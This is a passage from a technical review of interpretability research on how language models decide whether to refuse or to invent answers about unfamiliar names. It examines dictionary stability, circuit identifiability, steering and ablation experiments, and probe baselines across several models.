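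Stability also depends on the SAE's design. TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token, were the least stable. Paulo and Belrose, like Gerasimov and colleagues, found more agreement between SAEs trained with the older penalty on total activity, although these SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. SAEs with JumpReLU, the activation function in Haiku's CLT, fell in between. These comparisons give some reason to expect Haiku's dictionary to be more stable than the TopK transcoders in the table, but none of the studies compared seeds for a cross-layer transcoder.

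### Whether a whole circuit would come back

Suppose that a circuit diagram depends on five features, and that each would reappear in a new dictionary with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that all five reappear is

$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024,$$

or 0.24%. If this were the right calculation, almost no circuit would survive a change of seed.

It is too pessimistic, mainly because features differ greatly in how stable they are. Gerasimov and colleagues took each feature in one of their GPT-2 SAEs and counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match. About half the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and about a tenth in at most 5%, with relatively few near the middle. Five features that each reappear 95% of the time would all reappear together about 77% of the time, even if they were independent.

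Researchers choose a circuit's features for their large effect on the output rather than at random, and such features may well be the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing random sets of stable features, and sets of unstable features four times as large because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features damaged both the reconstruction and next-token prediction far more.

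The five features may also not be independent. If they always appeared or disappeared together, the chance of all five returning would be 30%, not 0.24%. And a supernode may not need all its members. Even with independence, at least one of the five would return with probability $1 - 0.7^5$, or 83%.

This is only limited reassurance about the hallucination circuit, because Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance on ordinary web text, where a feature for declining a question about an obscure person would hardly ever be active. Such a feature could decide the answer to one prompt and still have almost no effect on average. Their unstable features were also more often about spelling. Automatically generated descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of them, against 11% of the stable ones, and several of the published examples concern names or fragments of names. Some "unknown name"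 features could be of this kind, responding to rare pieces of a surname.

The example with $x$, $y$ and $z$ suggests another reason for optimism, which is that the information may survive even when the individual features do not. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions occupied by one SAE's unstable features accounted for the unstable features in other SAEs nearly as well as for its own. They then reproduced the effect in artificial data with 32 dimensions, built from 80 unrestricted features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but each of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs had found the plane but divided it into different features each time. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable feature in a language model arises this way.

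A second dictionary for Haiku might contain none of the original "unknown name" features and still represent whether a name is unfamiliar. The labels would then refer to something real, but the individual features grouped under each label would be partly arbitrary.

For an attribution graph to hold up when the feature dictionary changes, its connections have to survive as well as its features. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M with SAEs from six seeds. Li scored how much of one seed's graph another seed's features could reproduce, where 1 is a perfect copy and 0 is no better than an empty graph. Pairing features one to one gave a score of 0.22. Writing each feature as a combination of a few features from the other seed raised it to 0.57, which fits the idea that the SAEs share a space but divide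 it into features differently.

The score was higher, at 0.85, for the part of the graph involving features active on the given text. But it fell to 0.47 when Li allowed the second dictionary to use only its own active features, as a standard graph does. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff for being active recovered 73% of the loss. A connection between two active features in one dictionary can therefore involve an inactive feature in another, and a standard graph would leave it out. This is a particular worry for explanations that attribute an answer to refusal features being inactive. Li's seed test used TopK SAEs in a very small model, so the size of the effect could be quite different in Haiku.

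### Narrow features and broad labels

Dictionaries of different sizes also tend to divide concepts at different levels of detail. In feature splitting, a broad feature in a small dictionary is replaced by several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In feature absorption, a narrow feature covers some of the cases that belong to a broad one, and the broad feature doesn't activate on them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

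In their test of twelve prompts for the word "during", no feature was active on all twelve, which is a clear case of splitting. Features also became less general as the CLT grew. Haiku itself may still have a general signal for the word, because the penalty on active features could have led the CLT to split that signal across several features.

Peng and colleagues show how this can happen, using features for the first letters of words. In a 512-feature SAE, one feature was active on 88% to 100% of the words beginning with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". In a 2,048-feature SAE, the nearest equivalent was still active on all the "ah" words but on only 24% of the "ab" words, because separate, narrower features were active on the rest. In a 131,072-feature SAE, the general feature had reappeared and was active on at least 93% of each group, alongside the narrower features.

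They attribute this to the limit on active features, which favors merging features. A word starting with "ab" takes two active features if "starts with a" and "starts with ab" are separate, but only one if they are merged. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active features as the largest. They conclude that Anthropic's earlier dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet probably allowed too few active features. If Haiku's CLT also allows too few, the model could have a general signal for unfamiliar names that appears in the dictionary only in pieces.

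Because of splitting, the "unknown name" features found with Michael Batkin may cover only some kinds of unfamiliar name. Because of absorption, a very famous person may have dedicated features that activate instead of the general "known entity" feature, which could then be inactive for a name the model knows. Differences in strength are also hard to interpret. The "known answer" features were weaker for Andrej Karpathy than for Michael Jordan, which could mean that Haiku recognised Karpathy less strongly, or that other features represented part of the recognition.

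### Lookup tables and circles

Changing the dictionary sometimes changes the apparent form of a computation as well as its level of detail. One example is addition, which Lindsey and colleagues discuss in the landscape report. Work with other methods suggests that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but attribution graphs of the same task show something like a lookup table, with separate features for particular combinations of inputs.

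Last digits can be added using angles or a lookup table. If the digits 0 to 9 are spaced 36 degrees apart around a circle, 7 is at 252 degrees and 9 is at 324 degrees. Their angles add up to 576 degrees, which is one full turn plus 216 degrees. That is the position of 6, the last digit of 7 + 9, and the same rule works for every pair of digits. A lookup table gets the same answers with a separate entry for each kind of pair. Lindsey and colleagues write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure, because transcoder training rewards keeping the information but not its geometry.

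Later evidence has weakened this contrast. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* searched three open-source transcoders for features matching 28 neurons that earlier work had linked to addition in Llama 3.1 8B. These neurons' responses repeat at regular intervals as the numbers increase. The transcoders contained features that matched many of the neurons, and removing those features' contributions cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. So a transcoder can keep the periodic structure, but a researcher who labels features one at a time may miss it.

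Familiarity could raise a similar problem, since people and papers can be known to different degrees. If Haiku represents familiarity on a continuous scale, a sparse dictionary might still divide it into "unknown name" features at one end and "known entity" features at the other, and the diagram would then show two distinct categories. In that case, Karpathy's name would have fallen somewhere in the middle of the scale, where the push towards refusal was too weak, rather than being wrongly classified as known. Researchers could test this by asking about names that range from very rare to very common and checking whether the signals change gradually or jump.

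### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even with a stable dictionary, more than one explanation might fit a model's behaviour. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if ideal data would determine a single value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux and colleagues asked whether circuit explanations are identifiable. They trained networks on simple logical tasks such as XOR, keeping the networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. Many different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations.

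*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found alternative circuits in pretrained language models from three families, so they are not limited to toy networks. For each natural-language question, the study tested every subset of the group of neurons that a researcher would report as the circuit. Alternatives were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. This is a problem for explanations of hallucination, because a model that invents a paper title may well have been unsure which of several titles to give, even if it worded its answer confidently.

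It is less clear how much the alternatives differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that structurally different circuits did the same job in Pythia models, but they leave open whether this also holds for circuits made of features. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own circuits were interchangeable in the same way and found that they were not. The answer may depend on the task and the method, so it is unsafe to assume that a rival refusal circuit describes the same mechanism in different terms.

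*CircuitSteer* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for broad claims. It kept the dictionary for Gemma-2-2B fixed and drew a new sample of prompts. The circuits from the two samples shared 58% of their combined connections for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 77% for toxic text. However, averaging the decoder vectors of the features in each circuit gave nearly the same direction for both samples, with cosines of 0.97 and 0.90. Two samples provide only modest evidence, but the result agrees with the results on seeds in that a group's overall direction is more reproducible than its list of members.

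*Certified Circuits* (2026) describes a procedure for image classifiers that produced circuits with an average overlap of 97% across 40 seeds. A procedure that consistent can still pick the same one of several adequate circuits every time, so the overlap doesn't show that the circuit is unique.

### A second dictionary for the same model

No published study appears to have rebuilt a hallucination circuit with a second dictionary on the same model. Li's comparison comes closest, but it covers general text in a 70-million-parameter model with no chat training.

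Part of the experiment could have been done in 2025 without new training, because Ameisen and colleagues had trained CLTs for Haiku with as few as 300,000 features as well as the one with 30 million. Comparing these would test the effect of size, but testing the effect of the seed would need another training run. Someone who had not seen the original groups could label the features on the Jordan, Batkin, Batson and Karpathy prompts. The researchers could then compare the overall directions of the "known entity" and "can't answer" groups in each dictionary and check whether the connection between them was still negative.

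If the two dictionaries agreed on the directions but not on the individual features, the labels would refer to something in Haiku that can be divided into parts in more than one way. If the connection was negative in one dictionary and positive or absent in the other, neither graph would be good evidence for suppression.

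## What steering and ablation experiments establish

Experimenting on the original model is the best protection against a misleading replacement model. Researchers can raise or lower a feature inside Haiku during a forward pass (steering) or remove it (ablation), then check whether the model's answer changes as the graph predicts. For the hallucination circuit, these experiments mainly test the suppression and misfire claims.

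### Interventions on the hallucination prompts

When Lindsey and colleagues raised the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, such as chess, instead of apologising. Raising the "known answer" features on the Batson question weakened the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model invented a paper. The effect grew as they raised the features further.

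Lowering the features had the opposite effect. On the Jordan question, the model sometimes answered with a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball", which may be as close to a refusal as a one-word answer allows. On the Karpathy question, the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features became more active, and the model eventually declined to name a paper.

The graph for Batkin shows "unknown name" features promoting refusal, so raising them on the Jordan question should have made the model refuse, but it did not. Jordan's "known answer" features were still active and may have prevented a refusal, so this result doesn't refute the account. But it suggests that the "unknown name" features have less influence than the diagram implies.

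Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they needed intervention strengths "quite high" compared with the features' activations on the original prompts. They take this as a sign that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism.

### How constrained patching works

A CLT feature writes to many layers, so changing one is more complicated than changing a neuron. Adding the feature's decoder vector at every layer during a forward pass could count some of its effect twice, because one MLP's output may partly be a response to an earlier MLP's output. Ameisen and colleagues avoided this with a method called constrained patching, which Lindsey and colleagues also used.

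They first run the original model on the prompt and save its MLP outputs. Then they choose a new activation $a'_s$ for the feature and an intervention layer $k$, and calculate new outputs for the MLPs from the feature's own layer $\ell_s$ up to $k$:

$$\tilde y^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (a'_s - a_s)\, W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}, \qquad \ell_s \le \ell \le k.$$

Here $y^\ell$ is the saved output, $a_s$ is the original activation, and $W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}$ is the feature's decoder vector for layer $\ell$. Finally, they fix these MLP outputs at the new values and let the layers after $k$ respond to the change.

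Suppose the feature is in layer 1 and the intervention layer is 5. A second feature, in layer 3, will change because the outputs of the MLPs below it have changed. This is a direct effect, so it must agree with the graph, which used the same fixed weights. The second feature's change also can't spread through the MLPs in layers 3 to 5, because their outputs are fixed. The graph's predictions can fail only after layer 5, where mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or an indirect effect that the graph predicts may not exist in the original model.

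When someone raises the "known answer" features, the resulting fall in the "can't answer" features may therefore be trivial, depending on which layers the two groups are in. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence, because these are easy to interpret and don't have this problem. By that standard, Haiku's naming a sport for Batkin is stronger evidence than any change in the "can't answer" features.

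The result also depends on the intervention layer $k$. If $k$ is too early, the experiment leaves out much of what the feature writes. If it is too late, the features that would normally carry the effect to the output cannot respond. In the acronym example, the "Analytics" features act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond, so Ameisen and colleagues expected the effect of lowering them to level off before layer 13 and then shrink. They typically try a range of layers and use the one with the largest effect. This is a sensible way to test whether a feature can affect the output, but it overstates the typical effect.

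Attention patterns stay frozen so that the experiment tests only what the graph covers. Ameisen and colleagues also describe a looser method, iterative patching, which recalculates the features inside the patched range so that they can respond to the intervention. This captures more of the indirect effects, but errors build up as the CLT repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations.

### Why such high strengths were necessary

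Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of steering strengths ad hoc. Setting a feature to zero was often not enough to change an output, so they set it to a negative multiple of its original value. When they added a feature that was inactive on a prompt, they often gave it an activation well above its usual level.

The researchers suspect that the features play the roles shown in the graph but that the experiments capture these roles incompletely. A patch covers a limited range of layers, so it misses some of what a feature does, and each feature may be only one of several contributors to a step. The size of a group also matters. In the acronym example, one group contained a single feature and affected the output indirectly. Reversing the feature's sign had only a minor effect, but setting it to −5 times its original value had a visible one.

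This explanation is plausible, because if a dictionary captures a third of Haiku's familiarity signal, a researcher might have to triple that third to match the effect of the whole. But a large intervention can also work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. A CLT feature's activation is never negative on a real prompt, so a negative multiple puts it outside its natural range. A large change can also switch other features on or off. In TopK SAEs, Li found that this switching accounted for most of the change in feature coefficients after an intervention. A graph built from the originally active features leaves this switching out.

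### Four causal conclusions

The statement that "known answer" features suppress refusal can mean at least four things, and each needs a different experiment.

| Conclusion | Experiment | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| The features can make the model answer | Raise them on a prompt where it declined | The same change to random features, with the same search over layers, and a check that the text stays coherent |
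| The model needs them in order to answer | Set them to zero on a prompt where it answered | Removal of equally many random active features, and of possible backups |
| They normally make the difference between answering and declining | Exchange their values between matched prompts | A feature already known to matter, to show that the test can detect an effect |
| They do so by turning off the "can't answer" features | Raise them while holding the "can't answer" features at their original values | Holding an equal number of random features instead |

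The Batkin and Batson results support the first conclusion, although the paper's section on hallucination reports no matched control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines a suitable control: a random set with the same number of features in each layer, drawn from outside all the labelled groups. A control matters especially for Batkin because other features were already promoting the names of sports. Any intervention that weakened the apology, or forced the reply to start without one, might therefore have made the model name a sport.

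Evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. Pushing the features below zero disturbed the answers about Jordan and Karpathy, but that is not the same as removing them. Even if removing a feature left an answer unchanged, the feature could still play a part, because a backup mechanism may be enough to produce the answer on its own. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes this general weakness of such tests.

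The misfire explanation is about the cause of an error that nobody induced, so it depends on the third conclusion. A simple test would be to set the "known answer" features to zero on the Karpathy question, since they were inactive on the Batson question. Lindsey and colleagues write that they had to inhibit the features "substantially" and that a refusal came "eventually", which suggests that zero was not enough. If so, these features were at most part of the reason Haiku invented an answer.

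The fourth conclusion requires a test of the path between the two groups of features. In path patching, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes, a researcher changes what passes along one path and leaves the rest of the network untouched. Testing each link separately is not enough because causal dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive, as *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* also discusses. Lindsey and colleagues found that raising the "known answer" features lowered the "can't answer" features and changed the output, and they report that interventions on the "can't answer" features mostly went as expected. Both results could hold even if the "known answer" features change the output mainly by another path. The diagram would show the wrong route if raising the "known answer" features still made Haiku name a sport for Batkin while the "can't answer" features were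 held at their original level.

### Steering within the natural range

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested whether features normally cause a model to decline to answer. They used two SAE features in Gemma 2 2B-IT, a small open chat model, one for known entities and one for unknown entities. Ferrando and colleagues had already identified and steered both features. Che and Li first repeated the published steering, which adds a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. On 400 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity feature this way raised the share that the model declined from 33% to 79%.

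They then changed the feature only at the last token of the name, to compare a natural value with an extreme one. Setting it to about the 95th percentile of its natural range raised the share by 1.5 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Setting it to the value reached in the published steering, which is higher than any they observed naturally, raised the share by 12 points.

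A further test exchanged values between 148 pairs of questions, each with one known and one unknown entity. Write $K$ for the questions about known entities and $U$ for those about unknown ones. Let $D_{ij}$ be the share of questions of type $i$ that the model declines when the feature has the value it naturally takes on the paired question of type $j$. If $i$ and $j$ are the same, nothing has been exchanged. The two measures are

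$$\text{installation} = \frac{D_{KU} - D_{KK}}{D_{UU} - D_{KK}}, \qquad \text{removal} = \frac{D_{UU} - D_{UK}}{D_{UU} - D_{KK}}.$$

The denominator of both ratios is the natural difference in how often the model declines, which was 27.7 percentage points. If the feature fully explained this difference, both ratios would be 1. They were 0.12 and 0.07 for the unknown-entity feature, and 0.05 and 0.20 for the known-entity feature. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

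The weak results don't seem to be due to an insensitive test. When Che and Li set a refusal direction to a natural value, refusals rose by 29 points. In the small model Pythia-70M, swapping the values of 147 subject–verb agreement features reproduced about 95% of the natural difference.

These results don't transfer directly to Haiku, a different model in which Lindsey and colleagues steered groups of features. A group may capture much more of a signal than one feature. Che and Li got stronger results when they replaced the SAE features with a single direction equal to the average difference between known and unknown entities. In Gemma, removing this direction eliminated 61% of the difference, but installing it reproduced only 27%. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing it reproduced 89%, but removing it eliminated only 7%, perhaps because other parts of the network compensated. So even at natural values,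 a signal can be nearly enough to make a model decline without being necessary, or the reverse.

The experiments on Batkin and Batson are much closer to the published steering than to swapping naturally occurring values. They show that Haiku's answer is sensitive to these features, but not how much the features usually contribute to it.

### Detection without control

A model can also represent the difference between invented and real names and still fabricate answers about the invented ones. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B-it 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matched questions about real ones. A linear classifier on the residual stream at the end of the prompt separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards. Yet in their steering tests, the model fabricated answers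 to about 70% of questions about invented entities.

They wanted to know whether the direction that detects an invented entity is also the one that produces a refusal. They built both directions from the model's unembedding matrix, in which each token has a row $W_t$, the residual-stream direction that raises its logit. With $A$ as the set of tokens to promote and $B$ as the set to discourage, the direction is

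$$d = \frac{\bar W_A - \bar W_B}{\|\bar W_A - \bar W_B\|},$$

where $\bar W_A$ and $\bar W_B$ are the average rows of the two sets. The researchers picked the tokens by hand:

| Direction | Promoted tokens | Discouraged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | "I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This" | "The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1" |
| Refusal | "No", "cannot", "doesn't", "I" | "The", "Yes", "is", "It" |

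The two directions had a cosine of 0.12, or an angle of about 83 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space of this size typically have a cosine of about 0.02. In four models (two sizes of Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B), the cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20. It was also 0.12 in the version of Gemma 2 2B without chat training. Galeone and colleagues argue that an artefact of token choice would not recur across such different vocabularies.

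But they used the same token lists for every model, and the lists overlap. Both directions promote "I" and discourage "The", while "It" is on opposite sides. If all the rows were perpendicular and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of

$$\frac{\frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{20} - \frac{1}{20}}{\sqrt{\frac{2}{5}}\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}}} \approx 0.11$$

in any model. Real rows are not perpendicular, so this is only a rough guide, but it makes the recurrence much less informative. A better comparison uses a second detection direction, which Galeone and colleagues calculated from the average activations on invented and real entities. Its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, so the basic finding that the directions differ does not depend on the overlap.

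The steering results were mixed. Adding the direction from average activations reduced refusals. One SAE feature was active on 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones, but amplifying it to 50 times its normal strength changed no refusals, and the model lost two correct answers about real entities. Adding the hand-picked detection direction reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40%, without causing any false refusals on 50 real questions. That direction promotes words such as "Unfortunately", which tend to open a refusal, so the reduction is less surprising than it sounds.

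The protocol included 100 random directions of equal length and 10 directions built from irrelevant token pairs as controls. A direction counted as causal only if its effect clearly exceeded the effects of both sets of controls.

Galeone and colleagues then tried to repair the gap by rotating the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction:

$$d_{\text{rot}} = \cos 15^\circ\, d_{\text{det}} + \sin 15^\circ\, d_{\text{ref}\perp},$$

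where $d_{\text{ref}\perp}$ is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detection direction. On a new set of 115 questions, steering with this mixture raised refusals from 40% to 73% for obviously invented entities and from 13% to 60% for subtler ones, such as "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?". It caused one false refusal among 55 real questions.

It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the rotation, because the paper compares the rotated direction with no steering and gives no result for the unrotated direction on these questions. In an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, the model refused 85% of questions with the unrotated direction and 90% with the 15-degree rotation, a difference of one question.

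### What this means for suppression

Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine does not predict whether steering will work. In their experiments, a single direction completely controlled whether the model wrapped JSON output in a code block, but its cosine with a detector they built independently for this behaviour was also close to chance. Llama, with a cosine of 0.20, refused all the questions about invented entities by default.

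A low cosine is therefore not evidence against suppression. A recognition feature can turn refusal off without pointing in the refusal direction, as long as it writes something that the refusal feature reads. Suppose a model writes familiarity $k$ along one direction, and a refusal unit computes $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(1-k)$ and writes the result along a perpendicular direction. The cosine between the two directions is zero, yet raising $k$ from 0 to 1 turns refusal off entirely.

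The SAE feature's failure is more relevant, and it resembles that of the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question. Both suggest that a signal for an unfamiliar name may not be enough to cause a refusal. But the default-refusal account depends more on features for familiar names, which this experiment did not test. The SAE feature was also in layer 22 of 26, which may have been too late to influence the decision.

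The experiment may also have steered the wrong feature. An example on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread compares two features that both seem to represent "green". Lowering one made the model give the hex code for blue when asked for the hex code for green. But connections in the model suggested that only the other feature could change the answer to "What is the color of grass?"

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) also provides direct evidence that nearly perpendicular directions can be linked. The experiments used Gemma-4-12B and questions in Polish about athletes. The direction separating well-known athletes from obscure and invented ones had a cosine of −0.14 with a refusal direction from a later layer. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, and pushing towards "familiar" lowered refusals for the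 obscure and invented ones from 73% to zero, with the model fluently inventing biographies instead. The pushes were about 39% and 13% of the length of the residual-stream vector, much smaller than those in the steering that Che and Li repeated.

Steering with random directions of equal length never produced a refusal, but it badly degraded the text, so Brzezinka calls these directions a coarse control. The comparison shows that the familiarity direction has an effect that random directions don't, but other meaningful directions might have the same effect. The intervention also continued at every position while the model wrote its reply. Brzezinka concludes that familiarity can strongly steer refusal in this model, but that showing the model normally uses it this way would take further evidence, such as an experiment that changes the signal only while the model reads the question.

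## Tests on large sets of questions

With thousands of questions instead of a few chosen prompts, researchers can test features on names that were not used to find those features, and count errors they did not induce. But the questions in a large set may share superficial cues that predict a model's behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produces it.

### Recognition across thousands of names

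The Haiku study traced prompts about four people. Ferrando and colleagues took 34,734 entities from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The entities were 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. They prompted Gemma 2 2B and 9B to supply facts about each one, such as a film's director or a song's album. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they discarded the rest.

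This rule suits the recognition claim well because it depends on what the model can recall, not on how famous the entity is. It mislabels some entities. For example, a model might guess a city's country from the sound of its name.

For each SAE feature $j$ and entity type $t$, Ferrando and colleagues measured how often the feature was active on the last token of known and unknown names, and took the difference:

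$$s_j^{t} = f_j^{\text{known},\,t} - f_j^{\text{unknown},\,t}.$$

A feature active on 80% of known players and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.7 for players. They then chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. A feature that responded only to players would fail, because its score for cities would be close to zero. They found an unknown-entity feature in the same way, with the sign of the score reversed. They searched on half of the entities and kept 40% for testing.

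The best features were in the middle layers, and the team found similar ones in Llama 3.1 8B. In Gemma 2 2B, the unknown-entity feature was active on the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and on an invented film, "20 Angry Men". The team also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Share of new songs on which the feature was active | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
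| Known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13% |
| Unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |

The difference is in the expected direction in all three models, but the features are far from sorting every title. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the new titles activated neither feature.

Familiar names are also easier to predict from their first few tokens, so the features might respond to predictability instead of knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found correlations of at most 0.07 between a feature's activation and the probability of the token it was active on. They call these negligible. For a feature that is active so rarely, however, a low correlation is almost inevitable. If a feature is simply on or off, and is on for 0.6% of tokens, its correlation with predictability is

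$$r = d\,\sqrt{0.006 \times 0.994} \approx 0.08\,d,$$

where $d$ is how much more predictable those tokens are than the rest, in standard deviations. The known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B had a correlation of 0.067, so the tokens that activate it could be nearly a full standard deviation more predictable than others. The check is more reassuring for the unknown-entity feature in the same model, whose correlation was zero.

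### From recognition to refusal

Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat versions of the models on 100 questions about unknown entities, using ten random SAE features at the same layer and strength as a control. Raising the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question. They also altered the model's weights so that no component could write along this feature's direction, and refusals fell sharply. This result is useful because it doesn't rely on pushing a feature beyond its natural range, but the intervention is blunt because it removes the direction at every layer and token. Che and Li exchanged natural values of the feature only at the end of the name and found little effect.

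The known-entity feature matters more for the suppression claim, but the evidence for it is weaker. Raising it led Gemma 2 2B to invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, but reduced refusals only slightly overall. In Llama 3.1 8B, it didn't reduce them. Haiku showed nearly the opposite pattern, where features for familiar names had a strong effect but raising the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not produce a refusal.

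One reason may be that the features in Gemma also affect whether the model retrieves facts. Ferrando and colleagues copied activations from prompts about known entities into prompts about unknown ones to locate attention heads that carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head promoted "Raptors" and "Clippers". These heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to known names, and raising the known-entity feature increased it.

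The team tested this more formally by comparing the average change in attention with the change produced by each of ten random features. The known-entity feature had a significantly larger effect than all ten in both Gemma models and than seven of the ten in Llama. The unknown-entity feature had a significantly larger effect than nine in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but than only one in Gemma 2 9B, where the second-best unknown-entity feature did much better. A model steered towards "unknown" might therefore refuse because it can no longer find the fact, even if recognition has no direct link to refusal.

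Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors when a chat model answers. They removed all refusals and compared activations just before correct and wrong answers. The best feature in Gemma 2B, an earlier model, tends to be active on text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Its AUROC was 0.73, meaning it was more active on a random wrong answer than on a random correct one 73% of the time (50% would be chance). Some sign of uncertainty evidently precedes many errors. But this comparison doesn't test the misfire claim, which predicts a difference between errors and refusals, because it excluded refusals.

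The study gives strong evidence for the recognition claim and that it holds across four kinds of entity and three models. It gives some support to the suppression claim and does not test whether refusal is the default. It uses single SAE features, each from one layer and picked by its score on thousands of labelled names, while the Haiku diagrams use groups of features assembled by hand.

### What the question text gives away

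Researchers often test what a model represents by training a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations. If a probe predicts whether the model will refuse, the activations must contain information about refusal. But the same information may be in the question. A question about 2025 is more likely to draw a refusal than one about 1968, and a classifier could learn this without access to the model.

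Kazei (2026) measured how much the activations add in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, using 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. Of these, 143 concern well-known facts and 488 concern events after the models' training cutoff. The other 153 ask for obscure facts from before the cutoff, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony (Rod Steiger). Without these obscure questions, "before the cutoff" and "answered correctly" would be nearly the same label, so a probe for one would also appear to detect the other.

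The probes read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had produced any of its reply. Kazei compared them with four baselines that never see the model. One uses only the words of the question, and another uses simple properties such as its length and any year it mentions. The remaining two add the subject area and the question's category. For Qwen3-1.7B, the results were:

| What the classifier predicts | Always choosing the commoner label | Best baseline | Probe | Margin over best baseline |
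|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal or wrong answer | 73.2% | 82.0% | 89.4% | +7.4 points |
| The same, after the cutoff only | 62.6% | 77.4% | 87.0% | +9.6 points |
| Correct answer or not | 70.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% | +2.4 points |
| The same, obscure facts only | 66.7% | 83.0% | 80.5% | −2.5 points |

A classifier that sees only the question achieves most of the 89.4% accuracy. The remainder is still good evidence that Qwen's activations differ before a refusal and before a confabulation, Kazei's word for a confident wrong answer. In this model, the activations add little or nothing to predictions of whether an answer will be correct.

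The margin for telling refusal from confabulation was larger in Gemma 2 2B, at 16.3 points. In Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test splits. Llama refused 475 of the 487 post-cutoff questions it did not answer correctly, so its refusals were easy to predict from the question. The margin for predicting Llama's refusals was 18 points on PopQA and 25 on TriviaQA, two other sets of trivia questions, so a small margin can reflect the questions as much as the model.

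Qwen's refusals are also a problem for the claim that refusal is the default. All 147 were on post-cutoff questions. On the 296 earlier questions, the model gave 156 wrong answers and never refused. Kazei concludes that Qwen3-1.7B reverses the default-refusal account, with the model attempting an answer by default and refusing when triggered by a cue about the training cutoff. An SAE search also supported this conclusion, finding features for refusal but none that marked confabulation. The SAE result is weaker evidence than the counts, because the default-refusal account doesn't require a feature for hallucination either. Under that account, a hallucination would look like an ordinary answer in which recognition has turned off refusal. The counts are not conclusive, since many of the earlier questions mention familiar awards or offices that could have suppressed refusal, but if refusal is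 Qwen's default, something must have suppressed it on all 296.

Kazei worked alone, and the main results come from models with no more than 3 billion parameters. Qwen3-1.7B also graded the answers, including its own. For Qwen's answers, 87% of its grades matched those from another model with web search. With the other model's grades, the refusal probe's margin over the word-based baseline fell from 7.7 points to 3.9.

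### Forcing the first word

Kazei then used the refusal probe's direction to steer Qwen3-1.7B on 30 post-cutoff questions that it had answered wrongly. Adding this direction once, at the end of the prompt and at about the magnitude of the activation vector, made 97% of the replies begin with words typical of a refusal, mostly "As", but only 30% turned into actual refusals. When asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, the steered model began "As of 2024" and then named a different wrong director from the one it had named before steering.

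As a control, Kazei left the activations alone and forced the reply to begin with "As". This produced refusals on 37% of the same questions, and forcing "No" produced them on 27%. Steering along the direction of an SAE feature for refusal openings also gave about 30%. The simplest explanation is that steering determined the first word and the model then continued the sentence. With only 30 questions, a difference of 20 points between the methods could easily go undetected, so they may not be equivalent. Still, the result shows that a high rate of refusal openings is weak evidence of whether the model has decided not to answer.

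Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers almost untouched. The direction seems to control how the reply opens without adding or removing the fact.

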